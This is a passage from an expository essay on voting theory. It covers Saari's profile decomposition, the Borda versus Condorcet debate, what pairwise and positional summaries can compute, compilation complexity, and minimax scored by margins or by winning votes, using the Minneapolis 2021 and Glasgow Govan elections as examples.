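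Their method also shows how far scoring rules can disagree on one profile. Suppose we have up to m−1 scoring rules whose points are linearly independent after we subtract each rule's average. For any candidate totals we choose under each rule, as long as each rule's totals add up to zero, some profile produces them all at once. That profile may contain fractional or negative numbers of ballots, but we can scale it up and add the same number of every possible ballot without changing any ranking. With four candidates, for example, we can choose any three rankings and find a profile that gives the first under plurality, the second under Borda and the third under the rule that gives one point for each of the top two places. Saari reports that a single profile with ten candidates can give more than 84 million different rankings under different scoring rules.

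### Saari's four parts

For three candidates, Saari splits every profile into four parts, each of which affects only some voting rules.

- The *constant* part contains the same number of each of the six ballots, so everything ties.
- The *Borda* part, which Saari calls "Basic", adds ballots that rank a candidate first and removes the same number that rank the candidate last. On this part every scoring rule gives the same ranking, and the pairwise majorities agree with it.
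- The *reversal* part adds ballots with a candidate first or last and removes ballots with that candidate in the middle. It changes the totals of every scoring rule except Borda and leaves the margins alone.
- The *cyclic* part adds abc, bca and cab and removes acb, bac and cba. It changes no scoring total, but it moves the margins round in a cycle.

The parts have 1, 2, 2 and 1 independent numbers. The rank-frequency matrix determines the first three parts, which gives 5 numbers. The weighted tournament determines all but the reversal part, which gives 4. Together, the matrix and the tournament determine the whole profile for three candidates but not for more.

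This is how the five-voter profile splits, in sixths of a ballot:

| Ballot | Constant | Borda | Reversal | Cyclic | Sum | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| acb | 5 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| bac | 5 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 6 | 1 |
| bca | 5 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| cab | 5 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| cba | 5 | −3 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

In the Borda part, a and b tie, and each beats c by 2. The cyclic part adds 1 to the margins of a over b, b over c and c over a. The total margins are therefore 1 for a over b, 3 for b over c and 1 for a over c. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner only because of the cyclic part.

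In the eighteenth century, Borda criticized plurality with a profile of five acb, four bca and three cba ballots. Plurality elects a with 5 first places, although a loses to both b and c by 7–5. Splitting this profile the same way, Saari finds that the Borda part ranks c first and a last, and that a strong reversal part puts a ahead under plurality.

Condorcet's example against Borda has 81 voters: 30 abc, 1 acb, 29 bac, 10 bca, 10 cab and 1 cba. Candidate a beats b 41–40 and c 60–21. But b has 39 first places and 31 second places, while a has 31 and 39, so no scoring rule puts a ahead of b. Each candidate takes each rank once in the set abc, bca and cab, and also in the set acb, bac and cba. Removing ten of the first set and one of the second leaves 28 bac ballots and 20 abc ballots, and b wins.

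### Splitting the margins

The reversal part does not affect the margins, so for any number of candidates we can split a table of margins into just a Borda part and a cyclic part. Let β(x) be x's centred Borda score, the sum of x's margins. Then

M(x, y) = (β(x) − β(y))/m + C(x, y)

where C(x, y) is whatever remains. For each candidate, the cyclic entries add up to zero, because the Borda part already accounts for the whole of β(x). Engineers split the current in an electrical circuit in the same way, and Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, used the method to explain majority cycles. A cycle appears when the cyclic part is large enough to outweigh the Borda part. If it is smaller, the Borda part hides it.

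Zwicker points out that even a single ballot has a cyclic part. The ballot abc gives margins of 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and −1 for c over a. The cyclic part of each margin is 1/3, and the Borda parts are 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. Majority cycles therefore come from the cyclic parts already present in each voter's ballot.

The four-candidate table on which ranked pairs and minimax disagreed has a large cyclic part. Its centred Borda scores are 5 for a, 7 for b, −7 for c and −5 for d.

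| | Margin | Borda part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| a over c | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| a over d | −7 | 2.5 | −9.5 |
| b over c | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| b over d | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| c over d | 9 | −0.5 | 9.5 |

The total margin that Kemeny's rule maximises also splits into a Borda part and a cyclic part. The Borda ranking, badc, has the highest score on the Borda part, 13, but scores −11 on the cyclic part, for a total of 2. Kemeny's rule chooses abcd, which scores 11 on each part, for a total of 22.

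If we ignored the cyclic part, Kemeny's rule would sort the candidates by Borda score. Crisman and Orrison (2015), in *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory*, therefore treat Borda and Kemeny as members of one family of rules that differ in the weight they give to the cyclic part. We can set this weight to 0 for Borda and 1 for Kemeny. In the four-candidate example, b then wins for weights below 1/3 and a wins for weights above it.

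Borda always ranks Kemeny's top candidate above Kemeny's bottom one, and Kemeny always ranks Borda's top candidate above Borda's bottom one. Crisman and Orrison report that no other scoring rule has any such relationship with Kemeny.

The cyclic part also makes Kemeny's rule hard to compute. Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, finds that, for a broad family of rules that includes Kemeny's, winners are quick to compute whenever the cyclic part is zero.

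### Saari's case for ignoring the rest

Saari argues that the reversal and cyclic parts are noise and that voting rules go wrong when they respond to them. For the cyclic part, he starts from the three ballots abc, bca and cab, which he thinks should produce a tie but which give a cycle of 2–1 majorities. Two voters with the circular preferences a over b, b over c and c over a, plus one voter with the opposite circle, would produce the same counts. Saari concludes that pairwise voting discards the information that voters have consistent rankings. On this view, whenever the Borda and Condorcet winners differ, the Condorcet winner is the wrong choice.

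Saari's argument for the reversal part is that opposite ballots should cancel. Suppose five voters cast acb, five bca, three abc and three cba. Plurality ranks the candidates abc, with 8, 5 and 3 first places. If all the voters reverse their ballots, the profile doesn't change, so plurality ranks a first again. Borda and the pairwise vote give a tie in both cases. Saari therefore asks supporters of other scoring rules to explain who should win when one voter casts abc and another cba, and by how much.

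Some economists find this persuasive. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) cites Saari and reports a swing towards Borda in recent years, though the article itself argues for Borda.

### Replies from the Condorcet side

Most people accept that the ballots abc, bca and cab should produce a tie. Everyone Saari asked agreed, according to a 2000 SIAM News article quoted in *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*, a critic's web page. But this does not favor Borda over Condorcet rules, because any neutral Condorcet rule also declares a tie on these three ballots. Saari needs the further claim that adding a tied group to other voters has no effect.

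That claim is close to Young's reinforcement condition, which every neutral Condorcet-consistent rule violates. In the five-voter profile, the ballots abc and bac treat a and b alike, so a neutral rule applied to those two ballots elects both or neither. The other three ballots produce a three-way tie. Under reinforcement, a therefore cannot win the full profile alone, even though a is the Condorcet winner.

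A defender of majority rule can reply that the three ballots are not neutral between a and b, since two of the three voters prefer a and would elect a if c withdrew. In Condorcet's example, a would beat b by 41–40 under every reasonable rule if c withdrew, but Borda elects b when c is in the race. Saari answers that majority rule and Borda would agree on every pair if we first removed the cyclic part. *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* (2022) makes the same point about Arrow's independence condition, which both rules satisfy on profiles without a cyclic part. But Saari's answer helps only someone who already agrees that the cyclic part should be removed.

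The point about circular preferences is weaker. Every summary is consistent with some set of hypothetical voters, and the pairwise counts keep more information than the Borda scores, since we can compute the scores from the counts but not the reverse. Zwicker's analysis also makes it harder to dismiss the cyclic part as noise, because it is present even when all the voters agree. Saari accepts this and counts it in Borda's favour. With unanimous abc ballots, a's pairwise lead over c is no larger than its lead over b, and he thinks it should be.

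The philosopher Mathias Risse, in *Democracy and Social Choice* (2003), accepts Saari's mathematics but finds fallacies in how Saari reasons from it. In *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (2005), Risse argues that both the objections to majority rule and the case for Borda fail. He also thinks that Condorcet's defenders have no argument that should convert Borda's defenders. The decomposition supports this view, because it shows exactly where the two sides differ but gives neither a reason to change its mind.

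### Replies from plurality's side

Supporters of plurality can keep reinforcement, which every scoring rule satisfies, and reject cancellation. In the sixteen-voter profile above, a has eight first places and eight last places. A rule meant to find the candidate with the most enthusiastic support can reasonably choose a, and reversing the ballots does not change how many voters feel strongly about a. Supporters who take this position give up the idea that one rule should identify both the best and the worst candidate.

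They can also object that weak candidates can change the Borda winner. Suppose three voters cast abc and two cast bca. Every voter ranks c below b, and a majority ranks a first. Borda elects b, by 7 points to 6, because the two bca voters place c between b and a. If c withdraws, a wins 3–2. Plurality elects a either way. Chebotarev and Shamis list a theorem by Jeffrey Richelson that supports plurality on this point. By this theorem, plurality is the only neutral rule that treats voters alike, satisfies reinforcement, and is unaffected by candidates whom every voter ranks below the same rival.

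## What the two matrices miss even together

The rank-frequency matrix and the weighted tournament share only the Borda scores, so together they hold much more information than either does alone. With three candidates, they determine how many voters cast each ranking. This is no longer true with four or more candidates, and the two matrices then do not always determine the winner under some rules, including IRV.

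### Three candidates: recovering the ballots

The voters who prefer a to b are those who cast abc, acb or cab. The voters who put a first are those who cast abc or acb. Subtracting the two leaves the cab ballots:

number of cab ballots = voters who prefer a to b − first places for a

The same works for any ballot. To count the ballots that put z first, x second and y third, take the number of voters who prefer x to y and subtract x's first places. For the five-voter profile abc, abc, bca, cab, bac, this gives:

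| Ballot | Pairwise count | First places | Number of ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | b over c: 4 | b: 2 | 2 |
| acb | c over b: 1 | c: 1 | 0 |
| bac | a over c: 3 | a: 2 | 1 |
| bca | c over a: 2 | c: 1 | 1 |
| cab | a over b: 3 | a: 2 | 1 |
| cba | b over a: 2 | b: 2 | 0 |

So with three candidates, the two tables are enough to compute every *anonymous* rule, meaning every rule that ignores who cast which ballot. That includes IRV, which we can't compute from either table alone. The formula uses only the first column of the rank-frequency matrix, so the second and third columns add no information to that column and the pairwise counts.

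### Four candidates: IRV is lost

With four candidates, the two matrices together fix 10 + 7 − 4 = 13 of the 24 independent numbers in the list of ballot counts. With five candidates they fix 17 + 11 − 5 = 23 of 120, and with ten they fix 118 of 3,628,800.

Replacing the ballots abcd and dcba with acbd and dbca changes neither matrix. Before and after, a and d each come first once and last once, and b and c each come second once and third once. Each pair consists of a ballot and its reverse, so every pairwise contest is 1–1 in each pair. But the voter who ranks d first now has b as a second choice instead of c, and IRV uses that second choice if it eliminates d.

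Two elections with eleven voters each show that the two matrices together are not enough to compute IRV. Both contain 3 abcd, 2 bcad and 2 cbad ballots. The first adds one ballot each of abcd, badc, cdab and dcba, and the second adds one each of acbd, cadb, bdac and dbca. Each set of four added ballots puts every candidate once in every rank and splits every pairwise contest 2–2, so both elections have the same rank-frequency matrix and the same weighted tournament. However, IRV elects c in the first election and b in the second.

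| | With abcd, badc, cdab, dcba | With acbd, cadb, bdac, dbca |
|---|---|---|
| First places for a, b, c, d | 4, 3, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 3, 1 |
| IRV removes d, whose ballot passes to | c | b |
| Count for a, b, c | 4, 3, 4 | 4, 4, 3 |
| IRV removes | b | c |
| Last round | c beats a 6–5 | b beats a 6–5 |

Candidate b is the Condorcet winner in both elections and beats c by 7–4, but IRV elects b in only one of them. The example also works with nine voters if we remove the ballots badc and cdab from one election and cadb and bdac from the other. The candidates then have 4, 2, 2 and 1 first places, and the eliminations are the same as before. For more than four candidates, we can add the extra ones at the bottom of every ballot.

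Plurality with runoff needs only the two matrices, whatever the number of candidates. The first column of the positional matrix shows whether anyone has a majority and, if not, who the finalists are, and the pairwise counts decide the runoff. In the eleven-voter elections, a meets either b or c, who tie for second place, and loses to either by 6–5. With three candidates, IRV also goes straight from first-place counts to a two-candidate contest. With four, it has a round in between that depends on each voter's favourite among the three remaining candidates, which neither matrix records.

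### Dodgson's rule and Young's rule

Dodgson's rule and Young's rule both elect the candidate who is closest to being the Condorcet winner. Dodgson's rule measures closeness by the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots that would make the candidate one, and Young's rule by the fewest ballots we would have to remove. The pairwise counts show how many votes a candidate lacks against each rival, but not how many swaps or removals are needed.

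Dodgson's rule counts swaps of adjacent candidates, so moving a above b on a ballot takes one swap if b is directly above a and two if another candidate stands between them. In an election with seven voters, five cast acbd, acbd, cbda, bcad and bdac, and the other two cast either badc and cdab, or cadb and bdac. The positional and pairwise matrices are the same in both cases. b beats a, a beats c and c beats b, each by 4–3, and d loses to all three.

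Candidates b and c each need one swap in both elections, for example on an acbd ballot. In the first election, where the last two ballots are badc and cdab, a also needs only one swap, because badc has b directly above a. In the second, where they are cadb and bdac, a needs two, because every voter who prefers b to a ranks another candidate between them. Dodgson's rule gives a three-way tie between a, b and c in the first election and a tie between b and c in the second. With alphabetical tie-breaking, a wins the first and b wins the second.

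Young's rule depends on which rivals rank above a candidate on the same ballot. Suppose three of five voters cast cabd, dabc and bcad, and the other two again cast either badc and cdab, or cadb and bdac. Either way, every pairwise contest is 3–2, and a beats b and d but loses to c.

- With badc and cdab, we can remove cdab and bcad, and a then beats each rival 2–1. The other three candidates also need two removals, so all four tie.
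- With cadb and bdac, every ballot has exactly one of c and d above a. In any group of these ballots, a's votes against c and a's votes against d add up to the size of the group, so a can never have a majority against both. Removing ballots can't help a, and b, c and d tie.

So neither rule can be computed from the weighted tournament, even if we add the rank-frequency matrix.

Chevaleyre, Lang and Maudet (2026), in *Voting Compilation Revisited*, conjecture what information Young's and Dodgson's rules need if more ballots may still arrive. Young's rule would need the number of voters who rank x below every member of A, for each candidate x and each set A of rivals. Dodgson's rule would need the number who rank x above all of A and all of A above y. They say it is easy to prove that these counts are sufficient, but they could not settle whether the rules need all of them, despite spending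 a lot of time on it.

### Rankings within sets of k candidates

The weighted tournament records how voters rank each pair of candidates, so an obvious way to add information is to record how they rank each set of three, or of k. Such records are also useful when voters can't be expected to rank every candidate. Platforms such as Polis, which Taiwan's government used when drafting rules for ride-sharing apps, show each participant only some of the opinions others have submitted.

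Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, assume that we can choose any sets of at most k candidates and learn exactly what share of the voters ranks each set in each order. They prove that if there are m > k candidates, no method can guarantee a better chance of naming a plurality winner than the 1/m we get by picking a candidate at random. This holds even if the method uses randomness and chooses each set based on earlier answers. They prove the same for IRV.

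An election with twelve voters and four candidates shows how this happens. The ballots are 3 abcd, 2 bacd, 2 cbad, 2 dbac, and one each of abdc, cdab and dcab. Exchanging a and b on every ballot doesn't change how many voters rank any three candidates in each order. For example, both before and after the exchange, 4 voters rank a, b and c in the order abc, 4 in the order bac, 2 in the order cab and 2 in the order cba. But a has 4 first places and b has 2 before the exchange, and a has 2 and b has 4 after it, while c and d have 3 each in both elections. Plurality and IRV therefore both elect a before the exchange and b after it.

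Eight of the twelve ballots come from a construction that works for any number of candidates. For each set S of candidates other than a and b, some voters rank S at the top, then a and b next to each other, then everyone else. They put a before b if S has an even number of members, and b before a otherwise. Every S has the same number of voters, split equally among the possible orders of the top and bottom groups.

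Suppose we now hide one candidate.

- If we hide a or b, exchanging them makes no visible difference, because they are always neighbours.
- If we hide another candidate e, a ballot with e in the top group looks like one with e in the bottom group, except that a and b are the other way round. Both orders of a and b are therefore equally common for every visible arrangement of the others, and exchanging them changes nothing.

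But a is first on the ballots where S is empty, and b is never first. With three candidates, the construction gives abc and cba, and exchanging a and b gives bac and cab. These are the reversal pairs that show pairwise counts can't compute plurality.

Knowing only each voter's favourite in each set of k candidates is weaker than knowing the full order, so it is not enough to compute plurality or IRV either. IRV requires the favourites within sets of every size, because each round has one fewer candidate.

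### Which rules such data can compute

Any rule that needs only pairwise counts can be computed from sets of two or more candidates. For scoring rules, Halpern and colleagues give a complete answer. Suppose we go through every set of k candidates and give points for each rank within the set. Write C(p, q) for the number of ways to choose q things from p. A candidate at rank j on the full ballot comes r-th in

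C(j−1, r−1) × C(m−j, k−r)

of these sets, because the set must contain r−1 of the j−1 candidates above and k−r of the m−j candidates below. Each r from 1 to k therefore gives one scoring rule that we can compute. Halpern and colleagues prove that we can also compute every weighted sum of these k rules and no other scoring rule. For all others, the chance of naming a winner is again at most 1/m in the worst case.

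Each of the k formulas is a polynomial of degree k−1 in the rank j, and none of them is a weighted sum of the others, so their weighted sums give every polynomial of degree k−1 or less. A scoring rule can therefore be computed from sets of k candidates exactly when its points are such a polynomial in j. With k = 2, the points must fall on a straight line, which gives the Borda rule. With four candidates and k = 3, the points must satisfy w₁ − w₄ = 3(w₂ − w₃). The rule with points 3, 1, 0, 0 meets this condition, but plurality (1, 0, 0, 0) and the rule that gives a point to each of the top two (1, 1, 0, 0) do not.

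If a candidate gets one point for each set of k candidates in which a voter ranks them first, then each voter who ranks them jth out of m gives them C(m−j, k−1) points. For k = 2 this is the Borda count. With ten candidates and k = 9, it gives 9 points for first place, 1 for second and none below that. This is close to plurality, but a candidate with many second places can still overtake the plurality winner.

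Even when k is large enough, we may have to ask about many sets. With ten candidates, we need all 45 pairwise contests to be certain of the Borda winner, but at most 15 to identify any Condorcet winner. A knockout competition uses 9 contests and leaves one candidate who could be the Condorcet winner. That candidate then meets the 6 or fewer rivals they have not yet faced.

In *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond*, Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025) respond to these limits by designing new rules for such data. The rules need only each voter's favourite and least favourite in each set.

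### The least a count must store

A table that determines the winner of a finished election may not be enough if some ballots arrive late or each polling station counts its own, because the table must then be combined with ballots it does not include. This can require much more information. Copeland's rule needs only the tournament once all the votes are in. But suppose that a beats b in the first three votes, and two more voters then prefer b. If the early result was 2–1, b wins 3–2, and if it was 3–0, a wins 3–2. The tournament after three votes is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine the final result.

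In *Compiling the Votes of a Subelectorate* (2009), Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues call two sets of early ballots equivalent under a rule if adding the same ballots to both always gives the same winner. A summary of the early ballots only has to distinguish sets that are not equivalent, and the number of bits this takes is the rule's *compilation complexity*. The table below combines their results with those of the 2026 paper. The last two columns give how many independent numbers must be stored, including the number of voters.

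| Rule | What to store | 4 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | first places | 4 | 10 |
| Borda | Borda scores | 4 | 10 |
| Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs | pairwise counts | 7 | 46 |
| Plurality with runoff | pairwise counts and first places | 10 | 55 |
| Bucklin | matrix columns up to rank m/2 + 1 | 10 | 55 |
| Most first places, ties broken by second places, and so on | whole rank-frequency matrix | 10 | 82 |
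| IRV | favourites within every set of candidates | 18 | 4,098 |
| Top candidate of the most common ballot | number of each possible ballot | 24 | 3,628,800 |

Like Copeland's rule, every Condorcet-consistent rule based on pairwise counts requires us to keep all the pairwise counts from the early ballots. If two sets of early ballots differ in the count for any pair of candidates, we can add the same later ballots to both sets so that one of the pair is the Condorcet winner in the first case and the other is in the second. This holds for Copeland's rule even though it ignores the size of the final majorities.

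For IRV, each set of s candidates adds s − 1 free numbers, because the first-choice counts within the set add up to the number of voters. With four candidates, the 6 pairs, 4 triples and the full set give 6 + 8 + 3 = 17 numbers, and the number of voters brings the total to 18. With m candidates the total is m × 2^(m−1) − 2^m + 2, which more than doubles with each candidate added after the second.

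We can compute both matrices from this table for IRV. The favourites within pairs are the pairwise counts. For the rank-frequency matrix, we start with the number of voters who rank x above all of A, for every set A. Inclusion-exclusion then gives the number who have exactly a given set of rivals above x, and adding these numbers over sets of the same size gives the matrix. With four candidates, the two matrices therefore provide 13 of the 18 numbers that IRV needs. The same use of inclusion-exclusion shows that the table conjectured for Young's rule holds the same information as the table for IRV, although Chevaleyre and colleagues list them separately.

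We can store less about the ballots counted so far if we know how many are still to come. Xia and Conitzer give an example with plurality in *Compilation Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (2010). If a has 10 votes, b has 3 and only 4 ballots are outstanding, b can't catch up, so we can record b as 5 behind instead of 7 without affecting the result. Lowering both recorded totals by 5 then leaves 5 and 0. For most of the rules they study, the storage needed depends on the smaller of the number of ballots counted and the number outstanding. They also correct mistakes in two of the 2009 proofs, on Borda and on Condorcet-consistent rules, and leave IRV for future work.

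### Adding up precinct totals

The 2009 paper connects these results to public trust in the count. Under plurality, each precinct can publish one number per candidate. Party representatives can check the local count, newspapers can print it, and anyone can add up the precincts to confirm the winner. A table allows the same check only if the table for the whole electorate can be computed from the precinct tables. The pairwise counts and the rank-frequency matrix meet this condition because they can be added across precincts, but the tournament does not.

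Under IRV, a precinct with 500 ballots and ten candidates would have to publish 4,098 numbers, so it would be simpler to publish the ballots. Sending them to a central office is easy, because a ranking of ten candidates fits in 22 bits and the whole precinct in less than 1.4 kilobytes. Checking the result by hand is difficult, because no short list of local totals is enough. Publishing every ballot lets anyone rerun the count on a computer, but it can also expose voters. Someone buying votes could ask for an unusual order of the lower candidates and then look for it in the published list.

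Precincts can avoid the large table by counting in rounds. Each precinct reports its first-place counts, the central office adds them up and announces who is eliminated, and the precincts recount without them. For ten candidates this takes at most 10 + 9 + ... + 2 = 54 numbers from each precinct, but the precincts must keep the ballots available and wait for one another at every round, and late ballots can change an early elimination and force a recount. Plurality with runoff needs 55 numbers from each precinct, which the precinct can publish all at once.

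## Ballots with ties or unranked candidates

Most public elections with ranked ballots let voters leave candidates off, and some voting websites also let them tie candidates. Theorists usually treat the unranked candidates on a ballot as tied with one another below all the ranked ones. With three candidates a, b and c, a voter who lists only a is treated as preferring a to both b and c, with no preference between b and c. A voter who lists a and then b has in effect cast the full ranking abc, because only c is left.

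When every ballot ranks all the candidates without ties, the number of ballots ranking a above b and the number ranking b above a add up to n, the total number of ballots. With ties, the sum can be less than n, and pairwise summaries that were equivalent on complete ballots no longer hold the same information.

### Five pairwise summaries

Let the *strict count* N(x, y) be the number of voters who rank x above y, and let the *weak count* W(x, y) be the number who rank x above y or tie them. The weak count includes every voter who does not rank y above x, so W(x, y) = n − N(y, x). Both counts give the same margin, because N(x, y) − N(y, x) = W(x, y) − W(y, x).

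The four elections below have two candidates and a margin of 1 for a over b. A ballot that ties them appears as a=b.

| Ballots | Strict counts | Weak counts | n | Strict Pareto elects | Weak Pareto elects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1–0 | 1–0 | 1 | a | a |
| ab, a=b | 1–0 | 2–1 | 2 | a, b | a |
| ab, ab, ba | 2–1 | 2–1 | 3 | a, b | a, b |
| ab, a=b, a=b | 1–0 | 3–2 | 3 | a, b | a |

With ties, the Pareto rule has two versions. The strict version rejects y if every voter ranks some rival x above y. The weak version rejects y if there is a rival x such that nobody ranks y above x and at least one voter ranks x above y.

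The strict Pareto rule gives different results in the first two elections, although their strict counts are the same, because it has to check whether N(x, y) equals n. Weak counts are enough to compute it, since N(x, y) = n exactly when W(y, x) = 0, and so are the margins together with n. The weak Pareto rule needs the strict counts. Its result differs between the second and third elections, which have the same weak counts, and between the third and fourth, which have the same margin and n.

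```
              strict counts and n
            /          |          \
strict counts    weak counts    margins and n
            \          |          /
                    margins
```

Each summary determines the ones linked below it. No summary in the middle row determines another, but any two of them determine the top summary. On complete ballots, the top four hold the same information.

Ding and colleagues call a rule *head-to-head* if it needs only the strict counts and n, and C2 if it needs only the strict counts. They point out that Fishburn defined C2 for complete ballots, so his definition does not settle what C2 should mean when ballots have ties.

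### Minimax with margins and with winning votes

Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is mildest. We can measure a defeat by its margin or by its *winning votes*, the number of voters on the winning side. On complete ballots the choice makes no difference, but it does here, where four voters cast abc, two cast bca and three list only c:

| Contest | Result | Voters taking no side | Margin | Winning votes |
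|---|---|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 4–2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| b beats c | 6–3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| c beats a | 5–4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Every candidate loses one pairwise contest. Minimax on margins elects a, whose loss has the smallest margin, while minimax on winning votes elects b, whose loss has the fewest voters preferring the opponent. The margins include both odd and even numbers, which is impossible with complete ballots.

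Only lost contests count towards the score. Ding and colleagues' formula for winning votes omits this restriction. They report that the rule always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, but without the restriction it can fail to do so when voters may tie candidates.

Schulze's rule and ranked pairs face the same choice, and *Stable Voting* (2021) mentions it for the rule of that name.

### Minneapolis and Glasgow

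In the 2021 election for the Minneapolis Ward 2 council seat, IRV elected Robin Wonsley Worlobah over the other two leading candidates, Cam Gordon and Yusra Arab. *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune and McCune, 2021) gives the 8,915 ballots that remained after the two weakest candidates were eliminated. Of these, 2,886 list only one of the three leaders.

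| Contest | Result | Voters taking no side | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab beats Gordon | 4,324–4,099 | 492 | 225 |
| Gordon beats Worlobah | 3,708–3,635 | 1,572 | 73 |
| Worlobah beats Arab | 4,056–4,037 | 822 | 19 |

Minimax on margins elects Arab, who lost by only 19 votes. Minimax on winning votes elects Worlobah, because only 3,708 voters preferred the candidate who beat Worlobah.

That number is low because 1,572 of Arab's supporters listed nobody else and so expressed no preference between Gordon and Worlobah. Suppose 698 of them had also ranked the other two, half in each order. No margin would have changed, but 4,057 voters would have ranked Gordon over Worlobah, one more than the number who ranked Worlobah over Arab. Arab would then have won on winning votes too.

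In the other real case that Ding and colleagues describe, the Govan ward of Glasgow in 2007, minimax on margins elects Stephen Dornan and minimax on winning votes elects John Flanagan. This single-winner contest is hypothetical, since the ward had four seats and the record of the count, *Council election 2007 Glasgow Govan*, shows that both candidates won one. The record also shows that many ballots were short, since about 1,340 of the 9,560 valid votes had no remaining candidate to go to by the last stage.

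The two versions can disagree only when there is no Condorcet winner, so Ding and colleagues measured how often they do so in those elections:

| Dataset | Elections | Without a Condorcet winner | Average number of voters | Share of these with different winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Voting website | 657 | 133 | 9 | 3% |
| CIVS voting website | 22,477 | 6,050 | 27 | 9% |
| PrefLib political elections | 364 | 1 | 44,578 | 100% |
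| Otis ranked-choice elections | 458 | 2 | 74,840 | 50% |

Each of the last two percentages reflects one disagreement. The PrefLib case is almost certainly Govan, because PrefLib's *Glasgow City Council (00008)* (2013) contains that ward's ballots. In the Otis data, the disagreement is Minneapolis, and the other election without a Condorcet winner is probably the 2022 Oakland school director race. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) considers Oakland the cleaner example of a cycle, since Minneapolis voters could rank only three of the five candidates and complete rankings might have removed the cycle there.

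Only the CIVS figure rests on many elections. It amounts to roughly 540 disagreements, or 2.4% of all the elections in that dataset. For large public elections, the evidence is two disagreements in more than 800.

### Arguments for margins

For complete ballots, Ding and colleagues' theorem says that a rule uses only margins exactly when it satisfies Preferential Equality and Neutral Reversal. They extend it to ballots with ties by using three other conditions:

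- *Homogeneity*: copying every ballot the same number of times does not change the outcome.
- *Tiebreaking Compensation*: if two voters tie the same group of candidates, and then break the tie in opposite orders, the outcome stays the same.
- *Neutral Indifference*: adding a voter who ties all the candidates does not change the outcome.

A homogeneous rule uses only margins if and only if it satisfies the other two conditions. To prove that the conditions are sufficient, we first copy every ballot once and break each tie in opposite orders on the two copies. This leaves only complete ballots, so the earlier theorem applies if the rule satisfies Neutral Reversal and Preferential Equality. Neutral Reversal holds because we can add two voters who tie all the candidates and then break their ties in opposite orders, which makes them a reversal pair. Preferential Equality holds because we can tie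 two neighbouring candidates on two ballots and then break the ties either way round.

That last step requires ties in the middle of a ballot. In most public elections, voters can tie candidates only by leaving them unranked, so the theorem has to assume Preferential Equality separately for those elections.

Winning votes violate Tiebreaking Compensation. In the nine-voter election, suppose two of the three voters who listed only c now cast cab and cba. Their new preferences between a and b cancel out, but a's win over b grows from 4–2 to 5–3. Candidates a and b now each have five voters against them, so b no longer wins alone.

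Ding and colleagues also divide the path from the top of the diagram to the bottom into two steps. Among head-to-head rules, those that need only strict counts are exactly those that satisfy Neutral Indifference. Among these, the margin-based rules are exactly those that ignore every pair of opposite ballots, including ballots with ties. Winning votes do not meet this second condition. If four voters join the nine-voter election, two ranking b above a tie between a and c and two ranking a and c in a tie above b, the winner changes from b to a.

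The other argument concerns *positive involvement*, the condition that a winner must still win after we add a voter who ranks that candidate alone in first place. Minimax on margins satisfies it because the new ballot reduces each of the winner's defeats by 1, and no other candidate's worst defeat can shrink by more than 1.

Under minimax on winning votes, a voter can make their favourite lose by voting. Suppose three voters cast bac, one casts acb and three list only c. Then b beats a 3–1, c beats b 4–3 and a beats c 4–3. Candidate a wins because only three voters oppose it in its defeat, while four oppose b and c in theirs. If another voter casts abc, b and c tie 4–4, so b is undefeated and wins instead of a, the new voter's favourite.

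### Arguments for winning votes

When majorities form a cycle, any winner overrules some majority. Winning votes measure the size of that majority, while margins subtract the voters who preferred the other candidate. In Minneapolis, electing Arab overrules the 4,056 voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab, while 4,037 preferred Arab, a margin of 19. Electing Worlobah overrules the 3,708 who preferred Gordon to Worlobah, while 3,635 preferred Worlobah, a margin of 73. Winning votes therefore favour Worlobah, while margins favour Arab.

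Rules that use margins can also favour a candidate whom few voters ranked. Suppose six voters list only a, five cast bca and three list only c. Then a beats b 6–5, b beats c 5–3 and c beats a 8–6. Minimax on margins elects b, who lost by only 1 vote, although only five voters ranked b and six put a first. Minimax on winning votes elects c, whom eight of the fourteen voters ranked.

The disagreement is mostly about what a blank means. Margins count a voter who ranks neither x nor y as half a vote for each, which makes sense if the voter finds them equally good or bad. Winning votes count that voter as supporting neither, which makes sense if the winner ought to have positive support. But under winning votes, the strength of a defeat depends on how many supporters of other candidates filled in their lower ranks, and in Minneapolis that worked against the candidate whose supporters had left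 those ranks blank. I think this dependence and the failure of positive involvement outweigh the objection about thin support, although that objection is serious when many ballots are short.

A third reading treats an unranked candidate as not comparable with the ranked ones. Ding and colleagues cover it in an appendix and note that some voting websites offer it. It suits voters who have seen only some of the options, but a ballot that lists only one candidate then has no effect, which would surprise most people who cast one in a public election.

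### Borda's rule when ranks are missing

An unranked candidate has no single rank, so the rank-frequency matrix needs a convention for this case too. The simplest is to add a column counting the ballots that omit each candidate. Daugherty and colleagues instead replace a short ballot with the average of all the complete ballots that agree with it.

Borda's rule then splits into several versions. Suppose a voter ranks k of the m candidates, and the candidate at rank j gets the usual m − j points. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, define three ways to score the others when m = 3, and these extend to any m:

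- The *pessimistic* version gives each unranked candidate 0 points.
- The *optimistic* version gives each one m − k − 1 points, as if all of them were at rank k + 1.
- The *averaged* version gives each one (m − k − 1)/2 points, the average for the unused ranks.

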